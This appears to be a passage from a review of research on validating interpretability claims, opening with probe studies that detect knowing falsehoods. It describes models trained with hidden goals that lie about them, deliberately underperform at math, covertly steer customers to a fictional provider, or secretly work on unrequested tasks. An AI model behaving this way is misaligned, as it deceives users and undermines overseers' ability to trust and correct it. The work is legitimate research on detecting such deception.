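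In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a narrower target and more varied data. They tried to detect only *knowing falsehoods*, meaning statements a model believes to be false, and left out intent and misleading truths. They trained their probes on up to 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources. In nearly all of these, the conversation or common knowledge showed what the model should believe. For example, a model might misreport the result of a tool it had just used.

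Their most informative test used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Researchers had trained only one of them to pursue that goal, so only that model was lying. The visible text didn't help distinguish the two. Given one lie and one honest denial, a probe scored the lie higher 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Earlier in 2026, Alan Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on models with hidden goals.

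The researchers also used the probes to detect AI agents working on tasks the user had not asked for. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything it wasn't asked to do, and compared the probe's readings for the answers "yes" and "no". For an agent secretly working on another task, "no" would be a lie. On one benchmark, the best probe ranked a step from a hidden task above an innocent step 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 97.7 percent for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions.

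The probes did worse on some other models with hidden goals. One was supposed to do badly at math on purpose, and the probe distinguished its false denials from honest ones only 63 percent of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspected that the model did not believe it had this goal unless something in the conversation reminded it. When they included an example of the hidden behavior, the figure rose to 93 percent. This is a good way to defend a detector claim, because their explanation of the failure led to a prediction that could have been wrong.

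They explain another result similarly, but with less support. They trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on a free plan. The probe caught 94 percent of the false denials to business customers but flagged only 2 percent of the denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model "believes" it has no such goal when talking to free users. That is plausible, since training kept its behavior with those users close to the original model's. But a probe used only on conversations with free users would have missed the goal.

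A much simpler method did about as well as the probe on the eight models with hidden goals. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", without using its activations. The median score was 91.3 percent, against 90.8 percent for the probe. Information about lying evidently affects what these models are inclined to say, but this does not show that they use the particular patterns the probe reads.

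These results make a good case for using the probes as an alarm for falsehoods told knowingly. Calling them a deception alarm would claim too much, because the researchers did not design them to catch true but misleading statements.

### Where interventions fall short

A probe can predict a model's behavior even when steering along the same direction doesn't change it. Suppose a model's activations are (1, 1) when it is about to refuse a request and (0, 0) when it is not, and later layers use only the second number. A probe can predict refusals perfectly from the first number, but changing that number won't affect whether the model refuses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), cites research in which a probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behavior.

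Steering can also succeed without showing what a model represents. A direction that makes a model more polite might mix several concepts, or it might push activations to values they never reach on normal text. The *Case Study* of SAE features in the mechanistic validity framework, a set of criteria for judging interpretability claims, notes that steering experiments often set features to 5 or 10 times their typical activation, and that output can become incoherent at the upper end of that range. Joshi and colleagues conclude that successful steering lets researchers control a behavior but does not show that the model itself uses that direction to represent the concept.

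Replacing activations with ones the network produces for another input avoids extreme values. Researchers use such swaps to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, an approach called *causal abstraction*. They write down the algorithm and choose a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Then they swap the activations for one variable between two inputs. If the network's answers always change as the algorithm's would under the same swap, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

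The result of this test depends heavily on which mappings are allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping is unrestricted, researchers can match almost any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that at every layer each possible answer can be produced by some activation, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

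For example, suppose a network outputs whether two bits are the same, and one layer has a different activation for each of the four possible inputs. A researcher claims that this layer stores the first bit separately. If so, changing the stored bit to 0 on the input (1, 1) should switch the output to "different". An unrestricted mapping can act as a lookup table that replaces the activation for (1, 1) with the one for (0, 1). The output then switches as predicted, regardless of how the layer stores the bits. A different lookup table could produce the switches predicted by another algorithm.

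The theorem does not cover networks that cannot do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings for these networks in experiments. In one experiment, language models had to name the recipient in a text in which one person gives something to another. A complex mapping perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to models with random weights. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after the models were trained, and the match improved roughly in line with the model's performance on the task.

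The obvious response is to allow only linear mappings. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give this restriction some support, because later parts of a network can easily use information that is available in linear form. They knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear mapping. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits this pattern, since the curve that represents it lies within six dimensions that a linear mapping can pick out. But Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that use the size of an activation to store a symbol's position in a sequence, and linear methods would miss this. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping should be.

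Another restriction is to require a separate block of the network's variables for each variable in the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention without anyone knowing where the network represents each variable. Separate blocks specify those locations, but they don't solve the whole problem, because researchers usually have to transform the activations before they can find such blocks, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem allows any reversible transformation.

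Geiger and colleagues accept that a network matched by a strange mapping implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that this explains its behavior. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs. For example, if a model checks whether a price lies between two numbers, the same internal variables should predict its answers when the price is in Turkish lira. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this standard. A mapping they tested matched the algorithm poorly on names left out of its training data.

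Testing on new inputs seems a better safeguard than requiring linearity. It exposes mappings that only memorize their examples, without ruling out curves or other shapes that networks may use. The new inputs still have to be chosen well. If a "deception" dataset contains no true statements meant to mislead, changing the names in it would not show whether a feature tracks deception or just falsehood.

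Even with a good mapping, an intervention experiment tests only some of the possible inputs and changes. If 90 out of 100 swaps have the predicted effect, the true rate could easily be 84 or 95 percent. The uncertainty is greater if researchers keep testing until the result looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes statistical guarantees that remain valid when researchers check results as they go and use them to choose later tests.

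### Proposed standards

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the evidence they need. If activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from those activations. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can say that the change has this effect on the prompts they tested. To say that a different activation would have made the model refuse one particular harmful request, researchers also need to specify what else stays fixed.

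In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, the researchers judged that readers could take about half of them to claim more than the evidence supported. They describe these mismatches as potential. They counted words such as "encodes" as strong causal claims, though many authors may use such words loosely.

They also ask researchers to list the explanations they cannot distinguish with their evidence. A researcher who had tested only deliberate falsehoods and honest truths would include intent, falsity and knowing falsehood. This may be their most useful recommendation, because the next researcher can use the list to decide which data to collect.

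Lin and Liu (2026) make a similar proposal in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They want authors to list the assumptions behind their causal claims, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. None of the 10 papers they examined had a section on these assumptions, and a larger check of 30 papers gave the same result.

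Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a higher standard. They want explanations to be falsifiable, to refer to real parts of the network, and to trace each step from cause to effect. An explanation that predicts a network's outputs has *behavioral faithfulness*. It has *explanatory faithfulness* only if its intermediate steps also match the network's. For example, the "clock" and "pizza" methods of modular addition both give the right sums, so correct answers alone do not show how a particular network combines two numbers.

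This is the right goal for a claim about how a network computes something. But Sutter and colleagues prove that whether the steps match depends on the mapping researchers allow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also assume that a network contains an explanation for researchers to recover, while Williams and colleagues doubt that there is always one correct way to divide a network into parts. The project also depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize. If the conjecture is false, some networks may rely on useful constructions that nobody can describe well enough to test.

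The mechanistic validity framework is more of a checklist. Its *Case Study* grades typical SAE features using criteria from five areas, including neuroscience, pharmacology and measurement theory, and places them in the two lowest categories, "proposed" and "causally suggestive". Its main objection to labels such as "deception" is that researchers use the same passages, those that activate the feature most strongly, both to choose the label and to support it. It recommends checking that the feature stays inactive for sarcasm and fiction, and that steering it does not damage fluency or factual accuracy. Barez and colleagues propose a similar list but add completeness, meaning how much of a behavior the identified parts account for.

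Checklists like these are practical, but they can mislead if people only count the checks passed. *Case Study* treats poor agreement between SAE runs as a limit on how valid any feature can be. That is too strict if the runs recover the same subspace with different axes, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for many unstable features.

Even with these standards, researchers still need to check claims about the world outside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the subject the model was trained on, for researchers in that field to test. For example, interventions on the model could show that it uses Goodfire's Alzheimer's biomarkers, but only measurements from patients could show that the biomarkers indicate disease.
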